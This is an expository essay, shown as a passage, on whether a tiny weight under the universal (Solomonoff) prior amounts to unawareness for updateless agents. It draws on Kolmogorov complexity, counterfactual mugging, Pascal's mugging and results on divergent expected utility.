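# Whether a negligible prior weight amounts to never having considered a hypothesis

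## The universal prior, updateless agents and unawareness

A universal prior assigns a probability, before any evidence comes in, to every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is n bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simple hypotheses start with far more weight than complicated ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1964 as part of a general theory of inductive inference. Every computable hypothesis gets a weight above zero, but many of the weights are so small that they may make no difference to what a reasoner does.

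For a reasoner who revises probabilities in the ordinary way, a negligible prior weight can differ in practice from never having thought of the hypothesis, because the weight can grow as evidence arrives. It is less clear whether the two differ for updateless agents, which choose a whole plan of action using their initial probabilities and do not re-evaluate it using their later beliefs. The question belongs partly to algorithmic information theory, which supplies the weights, and partly to decision theory, which determines what an agent does with them.

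### Programs, code lengths and weights

The construction begins with a fixed universal computer, called the reference machine. A computer is universal if it can simulate any other computer from a description of it, and for most purposes you can think of the reference machine as a programming language. A hypothesis, in this setting, is a single program that gives probabilities for all possible observations. The statement "It will rain tomorrow" is not a hypothesis in this sense, because many different hypotheses agree with it.

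The prefix Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis h, written K(h), is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies h on the reference machine. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the idea with two numbers, each a thousand digits long. The first is all 9s, and a one-line loop prints it. The digits of the second are random, so a program that prints it has to contain more or less the whole number, which takes about 3,300 bits. If a hypothesis requires such a number, say as the value of a physical constant, its K(h) is also at least roughly 3,300 bits.

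K cannot be computed in general. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for h, but no procedure can certify in every case that it has found the shortest. K also depends on the reference machine, although its values on any two machines differ by at most a constant that is the same for all hypotheses.

The weights require self-delimiting programs, meaning that the machine can tell from the bits themselves where a program ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes a way to arrange this. For example, the program 10110 has five bits, and 5 is 101 in binary, which has three digits. The encoded version is therefore three 1s and a 0, then 101, then the program itself: 1110 101 10110, without the spaces. The machine counts three 1s before the 0, so it reads the next three bits as the length, 5, and then takes exactly five more bits. This encoding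 adds seven bits here and only 21 to a program of 1,000 bits, so the increase is proportionally small for long programs.

Requiring programs to be self-delimiting, so that no complete program is the beginning of another, keeps their total weight from exceeding 1. If every string of bits counted as a program and got a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length, the two strings of length one would get 1/2 each, the four strings of length two would get 1/4 each, and so on. Each length would add 1 to the total, so the sum would be infinite and the weights could not be probabilities. With self-delimiting programs, if a fair coin toss decides each bit, the chance that the tosses start with a particular program of length L is 2^−L. The tosses cannot start with two different programs, because one program would then be the beginning of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their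 chances sum to at most 1, a result called Kraft's inequality.

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, takes the inequality as the licence for the universal prior itself:

w(h) = 2^−K(h)

The formula does justice to two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation consistent with the evidence, and accordingly every computable hypothesis has a positive weight. Occam's razor tells one to prefer the simple explanation, and accordingly each additional bit halves the weight. Halving sounds gentle, but the results for encodings of quite modest length are extreme:

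| Shortest encoding K(h) | Weight 2^−K(h) | As much plain text, at 8 bits a character |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 | 1 character |
| 100 bits | about 8 in 10^31 | 12 characters |
| 1,000 bits | about 1 in 10^301 | 125 characters |
| 10,000 bits | about 5 in 10^3011 | 1,250 characters |

The last column is only a rough guide, since a good code packs more into a bit than ordinary text does. A thousand bits is about one longish sentence, and it already lowers the weight to 1 in 10^301. A hypothesis built around Rathmanner and Hutter's random thousand-digit number has a weight of about 1 in 10^1000. A hypothesis can have a weight this low without being bizarre, if it contains a lot of detail that no shorter description captures.

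The formula above, 2^−K(h), is the usual one, but it counts only the shortest program for each hypothesis. *A Technical Introduction* instead weights a hypothesis by the chance that random bits encode it in any way, so a hypothesis with a huge number of long encodings can get more weight than its shortest one would suggest. The post concludes that the two priors differ and that the alternative loses some mathematical advantages, including the guarantee that changing the reference machine alters weights by at most a constant factor.

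To make predictions, one takes the average of what all the hypotheses predict, each counted by its weight. The result is the mixture M. Writing x for a string of observations and h(x) for the probability that h assigns to observations beginning with x,

M(x) = Σ 2^−K(h) · h(x), summed over all hypotheses h.

Suppose there were just two hypotheses. One has a shortest encoding of 10 bits, and under it every observation is a 1. The other has a shortest encoding of 12 bits, and under it each observation is the toss of a fair coin. For the observations 111, the 10-bit hypothesis contributes 1/1,024 and the 12-bit one contributes 1/4,096 × 1/8, for a total of 33/32,768. For 1111, the total is 65/65,536. Dividing the second total by the first gives 65/66, the mixture's probability that a fourth 1 follows the first three. The real M does this with infinitely many hypotheses.

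Rathmanner and Hutter also describe M without mentioning hypotheses. In this description, M(x) is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its input is random coin flips instead of a program. The two descriptions agree up to a constant factor. Under both, M is an ideal rather than a usable algorithm. *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states that one can approximate M from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true value, but cannot compute it, even to within a chosen margin of error.

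### Judging a policy before the evidence

Agents can act on the same prior in different ways. Usually, an agent updates its probabilities on what it observes, then chooses the act that looks best by the updated probabilities. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that is best by its initial prior. A policy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every situation the agent might find itself in.

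Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, write this as a formula. For each policy σ, take every possible outcome o, multiply its value u(o) by the probability that o comes about if the agent follows σ, and add up the results:

U(σ) = Σ p(σ → o) · u(o)

The agent follows the σ with the highest total. It is updateless because the probabilities p come from what Macé and colleagues call "time 0", the moment from whose point of view it decides to be updateless, rather than from what it knows when it acts.

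The standard example is a thought experiment from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a being who never lies and can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it falls tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it falls heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if you would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has fallen tails, and Omega tells you all this and asks for the money.

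An agent that updates its probabilities rules out heads once it knows the coin landed tails. Paying would lose $100 and refusing would lose nothing, so it refuses. An updateless agent compares policies using the probabilities from before the toss. A policy of paying has an equal chance of winning $10,000 or losing $100, which is worth $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The updateless agent therefore pays, even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will never receive the $10,000.

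People disagree about whether this is sensible. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, the agent should refuse under both causal decision theory, on which only the effects of an act matter, and evidential decision theory, on which any correlation between act and outcome matters. Under updateless decision theory, the agent should pay because the decision affects both the heads and tails branches. Intuition is no safer a guide, because it can depend on how people picture the problem. A summary on the discussion site LessWrong credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the point that most people say yes once they imagine Omega as a regular part of the environment who makes such offers all the time.

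Two features of the example carry over to the question about tiny weights. First, the payoff in one branch, heads or tails, depends on what the agent would do in the other, because Omega can predict the agent's choice. Second, the agent's decision depends on its initial probabilities, regardless of what it sees after the toss. Let p be the probability that the agent gave to heads before the toss. The policy of paying is then worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only when p is greater than 1/101, a little under 1 per cent. An agent that started with p at half a per cent would refuse, since paying would lose it $49.50 on average.

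An updateless agent can still respond to what it observes. Its policy can be to take an umbrella when it sees clouds and to go without one when it sees a clear sky. The agent uses the observation to determine which part of the policy applies, not to re-evaluate the policy.

### Never having thought of it

Macé and colleagues describe agents as unaware when they "fail to conceive of some relevant hypotheses entirely", which is different from being unsure about those hypotheses. Their example is someone who plays a board game without knowing one of its crucial rules.

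Under the en passant rule in chess, when a pawn advances two squares from its starting position and lands beside an enemy pawn, the enemy pawn may capture it on the next move as though it had advanced only one. Imagine three players at a club. Ana has never heard of the rule. Ben knows the rule but assigns zero probability to the club using it. Clara also knows the rule and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the club uses it. Each reaches a position in which advancing a pawn two squares would be excellent if the rule is not in force and somewhat bad if it is, and all three make the move.

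Up to this point, an onlooker could not tell the three players apart. Then the opponent captures en passant. Clara's probability for the rule jumps from one in a thousand to near certainty. Ben's stays at zero, because Bayes' rule revises a probability by multiplying it by some factor, and zero times any factor is zero. He has to explain the capture some other way, perhaps as cheating. Ana had no probability to revise, not even zero. Asking her beforehand how likely the rule was would have ended her unawareness. She undergoes awareness growth, which means she conceives of a possibility that was missing from her space of hypotheses. Macé and colleagues stress that this is not an ordinary revision in the light of evidence. Ana has to form a new prior over a larger set of possibilities.

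The universal prior seems to rule out Ana's predicament, and Hutter claims this as one of its advantages. A new theory is a problem for other Bayesian methods because it was not on the list of hypotheses and it isn't obvious what probability it should now receive, especially if scientists already knew the evidence for it. His example is general relativity, which explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had already measured. The class of all computable hypotheses already contains every theory that a program can express, "including yet unknown or unnamed ones", as he puts it, so in principle nobody ever has to enlarge it. Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that in practice a hypothesis someone has only just thought of gets the weight 2^−K(h), as if it had been there from the start.

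Philosophers who work on missing hypotheses start from the opposite assumption. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* discusses a framework by Wenmackers and Romeijn in which a reasoner can add new statistical hypotheses after it has started learning. Open-minded updatelessness is the proposal that an updateless agent whose awareness grows should revise its initial prior and re-evaluate its policy by the revised one. A commenter under *In defense of open minded UDT* who helped formulate this proposal similarly describes becoming aware of something as a change in the prior's support, the set of possibilities with positive probability. By that description, an agent with a universal prior never newly becomes aware of a computable hypothesis, because the support includes all of them from the start.

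This holds only for the ideal agent. Because no one can compute M, Rathmanner and Hutter expect an approximation to consider only part of the full class, and an agent using one can be as literally unaware as Ana. Even the ideal agent gives zero weight to hypotheses that no program can express, so its position towards them is something like Ben's. Towards computable hypotheses it resembles Clara, except that its weight may be one in 10^301 instead of her one in a thousand.

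Clara had the rule in mind when she moved her pawn, but she did just what Ana did. This is called de facto unawareness, where an agent has a hypothesis in its prior but acts exactly as if it had never conceived of it. Hutter's point about completeness shows that the universal prior includes every computable hypothesis, but not that every hypothesis in the prior affects what the agent does.

### The argument for de facto unawareness

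One can now put the suspicion about tiny weights as an argument with four premises:

1. A hypothesis with a long shortest encoding gets an astronomically small weight.
2. A weight that small cannot change a choice.
3. An updateless agent's policy is judged by the initial weights, whatever the agent later observes.
4. Some hypotheses that matter have only long encodings.

Therefore an updateless agent with a universal prior acts, with respect to those hypotheses, as if it had never considered them.

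This argument is a reconstruction. Hutter supplies the weights, and Macé and colleagues supply the accounts of updateless choice and of unawareness, but neither work draws the conclusion. The third premise makes the argument apply specifically to updateless agents. Without it, one could reply that every agent will do as Clara does and change course once the surprising thing happens and the small probability rises sharply.

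For a single program, the first premise just restates the definition of the universal prior. But agents seldom care about a single program. They care about statements, such as whether a bridge will hold or whether an opponent is bluffing, and the probability of a statement is the sum of the weights of all the hypotheses that satisfy it. Whether a long encoding still means a small probability then depends on whether the probability is assigned to a program or to a statement. "Hypothesis" may mean one program in the first premise and a statement of practical interest in the fourth, in which case the argument would fail as it stands.

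The second premise does not account for the stakes. In the counterfactual mugging, the threshold was 1/101 because the prize was a hundred times the price, and a larger prize would have lowered it. A weight is negligible only relative to a particular choice, when it is too small to change that choice given the stakes and the rival hypotheses that favour a different one. The premise therefore needs an account of when these conditions hold. It also needs a time limit, because a weight that is too small to matter today may come to matter once evidence favours the hypothesis, which is the most obvious difference between a tiny weight and none.

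The third premise, however, asserts that this growth comes too late for an updateless agent. The umbrella example gives a reason for caution, because a policy may already contain instructions for the observations that would favour the unlikely hypothesis, and an agent can carry them out without re-evaluating anything. In the mugging, the coupling between the branches stopped the agent from acting on the news of tails. So we need to ask how much of an updateless agent's conduct depends on coupled branches, and what happens to the tiny weight where the branches are not coupled.

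The truth of the fourth premise depends on whether there are concepts with no short encoding at all. The answer may depend on the choice of reference machine, since an encoding that is long in one programming language may be short in another. If all four premises survive in some form, anyone who would build or be such an agent must still decide whether to change the prior, the rule for choosing policies, or the readiness to revise either of them, and what they would be willing to give up to do so.

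## What carries the weight: single hypotheses, statements and classes

The first premise is that a hypothesis has an astronomically small weight if its shortest encoding is long. This is true of single programs by definition, but it may not be true of the statements an agent has to act on, because a statement's length does not enter into the sum that gives its probability.

### Sentence length and probability

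Suppose the observations are an endless sequence of whole numbers and there are only four hypotheses. The encoding lengths here are only illustrative:

| Sequence | Shortest encoding | Weight, in units of 2^−14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 9 bits | 32 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 10 bits | 16 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 12 bits | 4 |
| 4, 16, 36, 64, … | 14 bits | 1 |

The statement "all the numbers are even and all of them are squares" agrees only with the last row, so its share of the total weight is 1/53, or about 2 per cent. Changing the "and" to "or" makes it agree with the last three rows, which raises its share to 21/53, or about 40 per cent. In general, "A and B and C and D" takes about as many bits to write down as "A or B or C or D", but it can never be more probable, because every program that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

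A statement is always at least as probable as the simplest hypothesis that satisfies it, so one could measure its complexity by the length of the simplest program that makes it true instead of the length of the sentence. This puts the two statements in the right order, with 14 bits for the "and" statement and 10 for the "or" statement. But the simplest program gives only a minimum for the statement's probability. In the example, the minimum is close to the true value, 16 units out of 21. The true value can be far larger than the minimum if a vast number of complicated programs satisfy a statement and no simple program does.

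Negations show the problem more clearly. Suppose the shortest encoding of a hypothesis is 10,000 bits long. Stating that some other hypothesis is true also takes about 10,000 bits, because you have to specify which one you are ruling out. Yet the statement is almost certain, because every program except one satisfies it. You can believe or bet on this statement, and it has a probability like any other claim, even if "hypothesis" means only a single program. Similarly, "the number is not 452" is a claim with a probability, although "not 452" is not a whole number.

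No rule that makes long statements improbable can work. A statement and its negation differ in length by a word or so, and their probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them has a probability of 1/2 or more. For example, it takes many words to say that a coin tossed by your brother's wife's first son's best friend will land heads, but the probability is about 1/2. That exact figure may come from experience with coins and not from a prior, but even without any experience, heads and tails cannot both be astronomically improbable.

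### Phrases that are not programs

A short phrase can also pick out a hypothesis with a tiny weight. Given a fixed list of all hypotheses, one example is "the first one on the list whose shortest encoding is longer than a trillion bits". The phrase has fewer than a hundred characters, but the hypothesis has a weight below 2^−1,000,000,000,000.

The phrase describes the hypothesis without encoding it, because an encoding has to be a program that produces the hypothesis. A short phrase can therefore describe a hypothesis that has no short encoding without contradiction. To follow the phrase as an instruction, a machine would have to establish that a hypothesis has no short encoding, and no general procedure can do that. In *A Theory of Program Size Formally Identical to Information Theory* (1975), Chaitin showed how much extra information would be enough. He used the halting probability, the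 chance that the reference machine eventually stops if coin tosses supply its program. Given the first n binary digits of this number, a program can find the first string of bits whose complexity is greater than n. Those digits, plus some fixed instructions, therefore encode a string that needs more than n bits, so the digits can't be compressed to much less than n bits. Turning the phrase about a trillion bits into a program in this way would take about a trillion bits of extra information.

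The hypothesis "the observations begin with a trillion zeros and then continue with ones" has a short encoding despite the large number, because a machine can follow it by counting to a trillion. Its prior weight is correspondingly large. In general, if a statement provides an m-bit recipe for a program that satisfies it, its probability is at least about 2^−m. This is only a lower bound, so a long statement can still be probable.

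The best defence of the first premise is that the universal prior was meant only for programs that predict the whole sequence of observations. This defence succeeds, because all the examples above are compatible with giving each program a weight of 2^−K(h). But it also means that one can't infer that a statement is improbable from how complicated it is to express.

### When adding up makes little difference

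Summing over many programs does not always increase the weight by much. Several programs can print the same finite string, but Chaitin proved that their total weight is at most a constant factor greater than the weight of the shortest one. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, uses this result to show that a program of length L that prints x accounts for a share of 2^(K(x)−L) of the total, up to a constant factor, where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A program 20 bits longer than the shortest therefore accounts for roughly a millionth of the total.

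The result means that, for finite outputs, writing longer programs for the same prediction adds little weight. The total can grow far more when the sum includes programs with different outputs. The result does not contradict the finding in *A Technical Introduction* that counting every encoding can give a different prior over hypotheses, because those hypotheses assign probabilities to observations of any length.

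### How much the long hypotheses weigh together

If infinitely many hypotheses exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so all but finitely many of them must be very improbable. It follows that complicated hypotheses must be improbable on the whole, but this has little to do with complexity, because the same holds if the hypotheses are listed in any other order. The argument also doesn't establish how far down the list one has to go before the remaining weight is small.

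*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* shows that if N coin tosses determine the N bits of a self-delimiting program, the chance of getting a program that halts tends to zero as N grows. That chance is the total weight of all the halting programs of length N. Each extra bit halves the weight of an individual program but doubles the number of possible bit strings, so the total can fall much more slowly than the individual weights.

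We can work out how slowly by counting the hypotheses whose shortest encodings are about n bits long. There are about 2^(n−K(n)) of them, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs n. Chaitin doesn't state the count in this form, but it follows from his theorems.

At least 2^(n−K(n)) hypotheses have encodings of n bits plus a fixed number for the instructions. Each of these encodings combines the instructions with the shortest program for n, which takes K(n) bits, and n − K(n) further bits, chosen freely. The machine runs the program to obtain n, then subtracts the program's length to find how many bits are left to read. Each choice of the free bits can specify a different hypothesis, for example that the observations begin with those bits and continue with zeros. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses a similar arrangement, in which a code for a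 length is followed by bits that the machine reads as they are.

There can't be many more. Suppose that N different outputs each have a shortest program of n bits. A machine can measure a program's length while running it, so it can get both the output and n from the same program. The pair of output and n therefore needs only a constant number of bits more than the output alone, and has a weight of about 2^−n. Chaitin proved that the weights of all pairs containing a particular number add up to about the weight of that number, which for n is about 2^−K(n). So N times 2^−n is at most a constant times 2^−K(n), which means that N is at most a constant times 2^(n−K(n)).

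The same limit applies to shorter lengths, and it shows that only a small share of the hypotheses we constructed can have encodings much shorter than n bits. Multiplying the number of hypotheses by the weight of each gives the weight of the class:

2^(n−K(n)) × 2^−n = 2^−K(n), up to a constant factor.

The weight of one hypothesis depends on n, but the weight of the class depends on how hard it is to specify n. Suppose n is 1,000,000, which has 20 binary digits. According to *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015), a string x of length |x| has a self-delimiting encoding of at most |x| + 2 log₂|x| bits, plus a constant. For this n, that comes to between 28 and 29 bits before the constant. The same formula gives the minimum weights in the last column of this table, leaving out the constant factor that depends on the machine:

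| n | One hypothesis with K(h) = n | All hypotheses with K(h) near n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1 in 10^301 | at least about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10^301,030 | at least about 1 in 400 million |
| 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10^301,029,996 | at least about 1 in a trillion |

The missing constant could matter for small n, but it doesn't grow with n. If the fixed instructions took another 200 bits to write, the class for n = 1,000,000 would weigh about 2^−229. That is tiny, but far more than the weight of each of its members, which is about 2^−1,000,000.

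### Why the remaining weight shrinks so slowly

A short program can compute some enormous numbers, such as 10^(10^10), which has ten billion and one digits, while most hundred-digit numbers need programs of more than 300 bits. The class of hypotheses with encodings about 10^(10^10) bits long can therefore have more total weight than a class whose encodings are about as long as some arbitrary hundred-digit number. This is why the total weight of all hypotheses longer than n bits falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero.

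Let g be any computable function from whole numbers to whole numbers. A program for g(k) needs only a program for k and some fixed instructions for computing g. Therefore, however fast g grows, the hypotheses with encodings just over g(k) bits long together weigh at least about 2^−K(k), which is at least c/k² for some constant c.

Suppose some computable function f(n) tends to zero and is always at least as large as the total weight of all hypotheses longer than n bits. Then a program can take k and search for the first length g(k) at which f is below 1/k³. The total weight of hypotheses longer than g(k) must also be below 1/k³. But we have just seen that this weight is at least c/k², which is larger than 1/k³ when k is greater than 1/c. So no such f exists.

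Andreev gives the corresponding result for numbers. For the weights 2^−K(m) of all numbers m greater than N to sum to less than 2^−k, N must grow faster than any computable function of k. An earlier paper, *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011), defines the same threshold and calls it more natural than the point beyond which each number has a weight below 2^−k. The two thresholds differ, but Andreev shows that they stay fairly close: if every remaining number weighs less than 2^−k divided by a little more than k, up to a constant, then their weights sum to less than 2^−k.

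*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) compares the sum of the 2^−K(m) with any series of non-negative terms that has a finite total and whose terms a program can calculate, such as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …. What remains of such a series after N terms is at most a constant times what remains of the sum of the 2^−K(m), so the remainder of that sum shrinks at least as slowly, up to a constant factor.

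An agent therefore can't calculate a cut-off length that guarantees that all longer hypotheses have a total weight below a given tolerance. The hypotheses it ignores may have a significant combined weight even if each one is negligible. This could matter for a commitment made before the agent sees any evidence, if many of the ignored hypotheses favoured the same policy.

### Short programs followed by random data

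A large part of the class consists of hypotheses that are complicated in an uninteresting way, so the counting result doesn't necessarily restore the importance of complicated theories. The hypotheses we constructed have a short program followed by arbitrary bits. They aren't just wasteful encodings of simpler hypotheses. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* notes that the number of n-bit strings with the greatest possible prefix complexity is of order 2^n, so at least a fixed share of all strings have no encoding much shorter than a code for their length followed by the string itself.

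Together, these hypotheses make the same predictions as a simple hypothesis about chance. Suppose each consists of the same 5-bit program followed by three bits of data that give the first three observations. There are eight such hypotheses, each with a weight of 2^−8, so their total weight is 2^−5. If the first observation is 1, four of the eight remain. Two of these predict a 1 next and two predict a 0, so together they give each a probability of 1/2. A single 5-bit hypothesis that the first three observations are tosses of a fair coin would have the same weight as the eight combined and make the same predictions.

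So the weight of the class does not make any particular intricate theory more credible. The counting argument shows that random-data hypotheses make up at least some fixed share of the class's weight, and the size of that share depends on the reference machine. It doesn't prove that they make up nearly all of it.

Random data can also matter in practice, because a program can use them as a parameter instead of printing them. A physical law might take 100 bits to specify apart from one constant, whose thousand random digits take another 3,300 bits. The law with one exact value of the constant has a weight of about 2^−3,400. But an engineer who needs the constant to only five digits gets the same answer from every version of the law that agrees on those digits. The weights of these versions add up to about 2^−117, because five decimal digits take about 17 bits to specify (ignoring the few bits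 needed to specify the number of digits).

Summing helps much less if every detail affects what the agent should do. Suppose a safe has a thousand-digit combination. "Some combination opens the safe" may be very probable, since it is true under a vast number of hypotheses. But opening the safe requires entering a particular combination, which differs from one hypothesis to the next, and no single combination has more than a minute share of the total weight.

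The first premise is therefore most plausible for hypotheses like those about the safe, where even small differences in the encoding lead to different recommendations. It is least plausible for hypotheses like the engineer's, where a huge number of programs recommend the same thing. To tell which case we are in, we need to know both the length of an encoding and how many of its bits matter for the decision.

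### One mixture, several lists of hypotheses

The eight data hypotheses together make the same predictions as the coin hypothesis, so the same mixture can be split into hypotheses in more than one way. The more basic difficulty is that the weight of a hypothesis depends on the split.

Suppose an agent is certain that its observations will be either all 0s or all 1s, and considers the two equally likely. We could list two hypotheses, "all 0s" and "all 1s", and give each a weight of 1/2. Or we could list a single hypothesis, "a fair coin toss at the start decides whether the observations are all 0s or all 1s", and give it a weight of 1. We could also list all three and give each a weight of 1/3. Each possible sequence of observations has the same probability under all three lists.

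The two lists look different once the agent has seen a 1. On the first list, the weight of "all 1s" rises from 1/2 to 1. On the second list, the only hypothesis keeps its weight of 1, and what the agent learns changes the hypothesis's predictions instead. Given the 1, the hypothesis implies that the toss came out in favour of 1s, so it predicts 1s from then on.

We can also change the weights in the universal mixture M without changing any prediction. If we admit hypotheses whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, M is itself one of the hypotheses in the mixture. We can then distribute M's own weight among the others, or put all the weight on M and give every other hypothesis a weight of zero.

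For an agent that uses only its predictions, the choice of hypothesis list seems to be only a matter of notation, since an agent that makes the same predictions has the same beliefs. The choice can still affect what we can prove about the agent's errors, because some guarantees depend on the weight of the true hypothesis. It can also affect behaviour if the agent is designed to use the weights themselves, for instance by seeking observations that would shift them.

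The mixture does limit the weight a hypothesis can have on any list. If a hypothesis h has weight w, then M(x) must be at least w · h(x) for any observations x, because the other hypotheses can only add to the total. So w cannot exceed the lowest value of M(x)/h(x). In the example, the agent gives any run of 1s a probability of 1/2 and "all 1s" gives it a probability of 1, so the limit is 1/2, even for the list that omits "all 1s". An agent with that list gives "all 1s" no weight but still predicts more 1s after seeing a 1, whereas Ben, who gave the en passant rule a probability of zero, could not predict his opponent's next capture.

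## When a tiny weight makes no difference to a choice

The argument's second premise is that an astronomically small weight cannot change a choice. Even in the simplest case, where an agent makes a single choice and expects no further evidence, whether the premise is true depends on whether there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be.

### How far one hypothesis can move a decision

Suppose an agent rates every outcome on a scale from 0 to 1 and has to choose between options A and B. Under each hypothesis, A's lead over B is A's expected utility minus B's. A's overall lead is the sum of these leads, each multiplied by the weight of its hypothesis.

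On a scale with range R, A and B can differ by at most R under any one hypothesis, so a hypothesis of weight w can change A's lead over B by at most wR. When A's lead from all the other hypotheses is larger than that, the agent chooses A whether or not the hypothesis is in its prior. If the remaining weights are then scaled up to restore their total after the hypothesis is deleted, A's lead is multiplied by a positive number, so B still can't come out ahead.

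For example, a 100-bit hypothesis has a weight of about 8 in 10^31. If A leads by one billionth of the scale, the lead is more than 10^21 times as large as any change the hypothesis could make. No hypothesis of 30 bits (about four characters of text) or more could reverse this lead on its own, because 2^−30 is slightly less than one in a billion.

The same limit applies to a group of hypotheses, with w replaced by their total weight, which can be far larger than the weight of any member. But reversing a lead of one in a billion would take more than 10^21 hypotheses of 100 bits each, all favouring B as strongly as the scale allows.

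The exception is when the options are otherwise exactly tied. Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. Under one 10,000-bit hypothesis the left button saves a life, and under every other hypothesis the agent considers, neither button does anything. The agent should press the left one, while an agent that had never conceived of the 10,000-bit hypothesis would have no reason to prefer either. However, an agent with the full universal prior would rarely face such a tie, because its prior also includes many shorter hypotheses under which one button or the other is better, and their contributions would cancel exactly only by coincidence.

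With infinitely many options, there may be no best option for the hypothesis to displace. Suppose pressing a button on day t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth 0. The utility approaches 1 as t grows, but whichever day the agent picks, the next day is better. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of this kind for AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its policy using a universal mixture. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, the paper requires a continuous utility function. Roughly, two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button example breaks this requirement because pressing after a million days is worth almost 1 and never pressing is worth 0, even though the two histories are identical for the first million days.

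### Payoffs that grow faster than their descriptions

If utility has no upper limit, R is infinite, and no nonzero weight is small enough to guarantee that a hypothesis won't affect the choice. A hypothesis with a short encoding can predict a payoff of 10^(10^10) units of utility. If its weight is 2^−100, multiplying the payoff by the weight lowers the exponent of 10 only from 10,000,000,000 to about 9,999,999,970.

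In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises in return to use magic from the Seventh Dimension to give him a thousand quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. If he puts the chance of getting the days at 1 in 10^30 and values ten livres as much as one happy day, the promise is worth only a trillionth of a happy day to him, so he refuses.

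The stranger now promises 10^40 days. At the same probability, the offer is worth ten billion days. Pascal could give the larger promise a lower probability, but changing an exponent from 18 to 40 adds only a few bits to a description. Even if it added 20 bits, the weight would fall by a factor of about a million while the payoff rose by a factor of 10^22.

Pascal could also argue that the stranger might do the opposite and take away 10^40 happy days from anyone who pays. But the two possibilities would have to cancel almost perfectly. If the promised outcome were more probable than the opposite one by 1 in 10^40, the expected gain from paying would be one happy day, as much as Pascal would give up by accepting the offer.

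### Expected utilities that do not converge

The problem can arise without a stranger who makes promises. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that puts a number into an unknown environment and gets back another number, which it cares about. The agent has tried finitely many inputs, and its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results.

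His theorem has two main assumptions. First, the probability of each of these functions must have a positive lower bound that can be computed from the function's number on a list of programs. The universal prior meets this condition because it gives the function computed by program number n a weight of at least about c/n² for some constant c. Second, the utility function must be unbounded, with an absolute value at least as large as some unbounded computable function. Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any untried input does not converge.

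The proof uses a function B, where B(j) is the largest output among those of the first j programs that halt on the untried input. B grows so fast that no computable function stays above it forever. For each j, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that agrees with everything the agent has observed but gives the untried input a payoff whose absolute value is at least B(j). This hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j), where q is computable. Since B(j) exceeds q(j) for infinitely many values of j, the sum of probability times utility has infinitely many terms of size 1 or more, so it cannot converge. Therefore, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

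Comparing two untried inputs does not avoid the problem. A small change to the construction makes the hypotheses give the enormous payoff to one input and always the same ordinary payoff to the other. The sum of the differences then also fails to converge.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and chooses a policy. The agent's utility depends on its entire infinite sequence of perceptions. If a program can find perceptions that guarantee utility above any given level, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find perceptions that guarantee utility below any given level, it is always undefined. Past evidence does not prevent this, because the environments in the proof agree with everything the agent has seen so far.

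De Blanc suggests four changes to the agent. It could care about something other than its perceptions, as people care about their families and not just about perceiving them. The theorem would then not apply. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, have an uncomputable utility function, or have a bounded utility function, which he thinks may be the simplest solution.

His example of an uncomputable utility function is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perceptions, which is unbounded. He says its expected value is finite, which is true for the prior he uses as an illustration, where program number i has a weight proportional to 2^−i, but false for the universal prior. By the counting argument in the previous section, hypotheses with encodings about n bits long have a total weight of at least about c/n², and they include enough sequences of complexity about n to add roughly c/n to the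 expected utility. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the expected utility is infinite.

An agent that has conceived of only finitely many hypotheses, each with a finite payoff, never has this problem. A hypothesis it has not conceived of adds nothing to its expected utility calculation, however large the payoff would be. With unbounded utility, a tiny weight is therefore very different from unawareness, because a hypothesis with a tiny weight can still dominate the calculation.

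### What a limit on utility costs

A bounded utility function makes the second premise much more plausible, but it also has unwelcome consequences. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) introduce them with a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers you a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for 100 years that works with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each seems worth making. After 50,000 swaps, you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years that works with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and you die that night.

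They show that every theory of how to value such prospects has at least one of three properties:

- It is timid, so that in some cases no increase in a payoff, however large, can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- It is reckless, so that an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough finite payoff is better than any finite payoff for sure.
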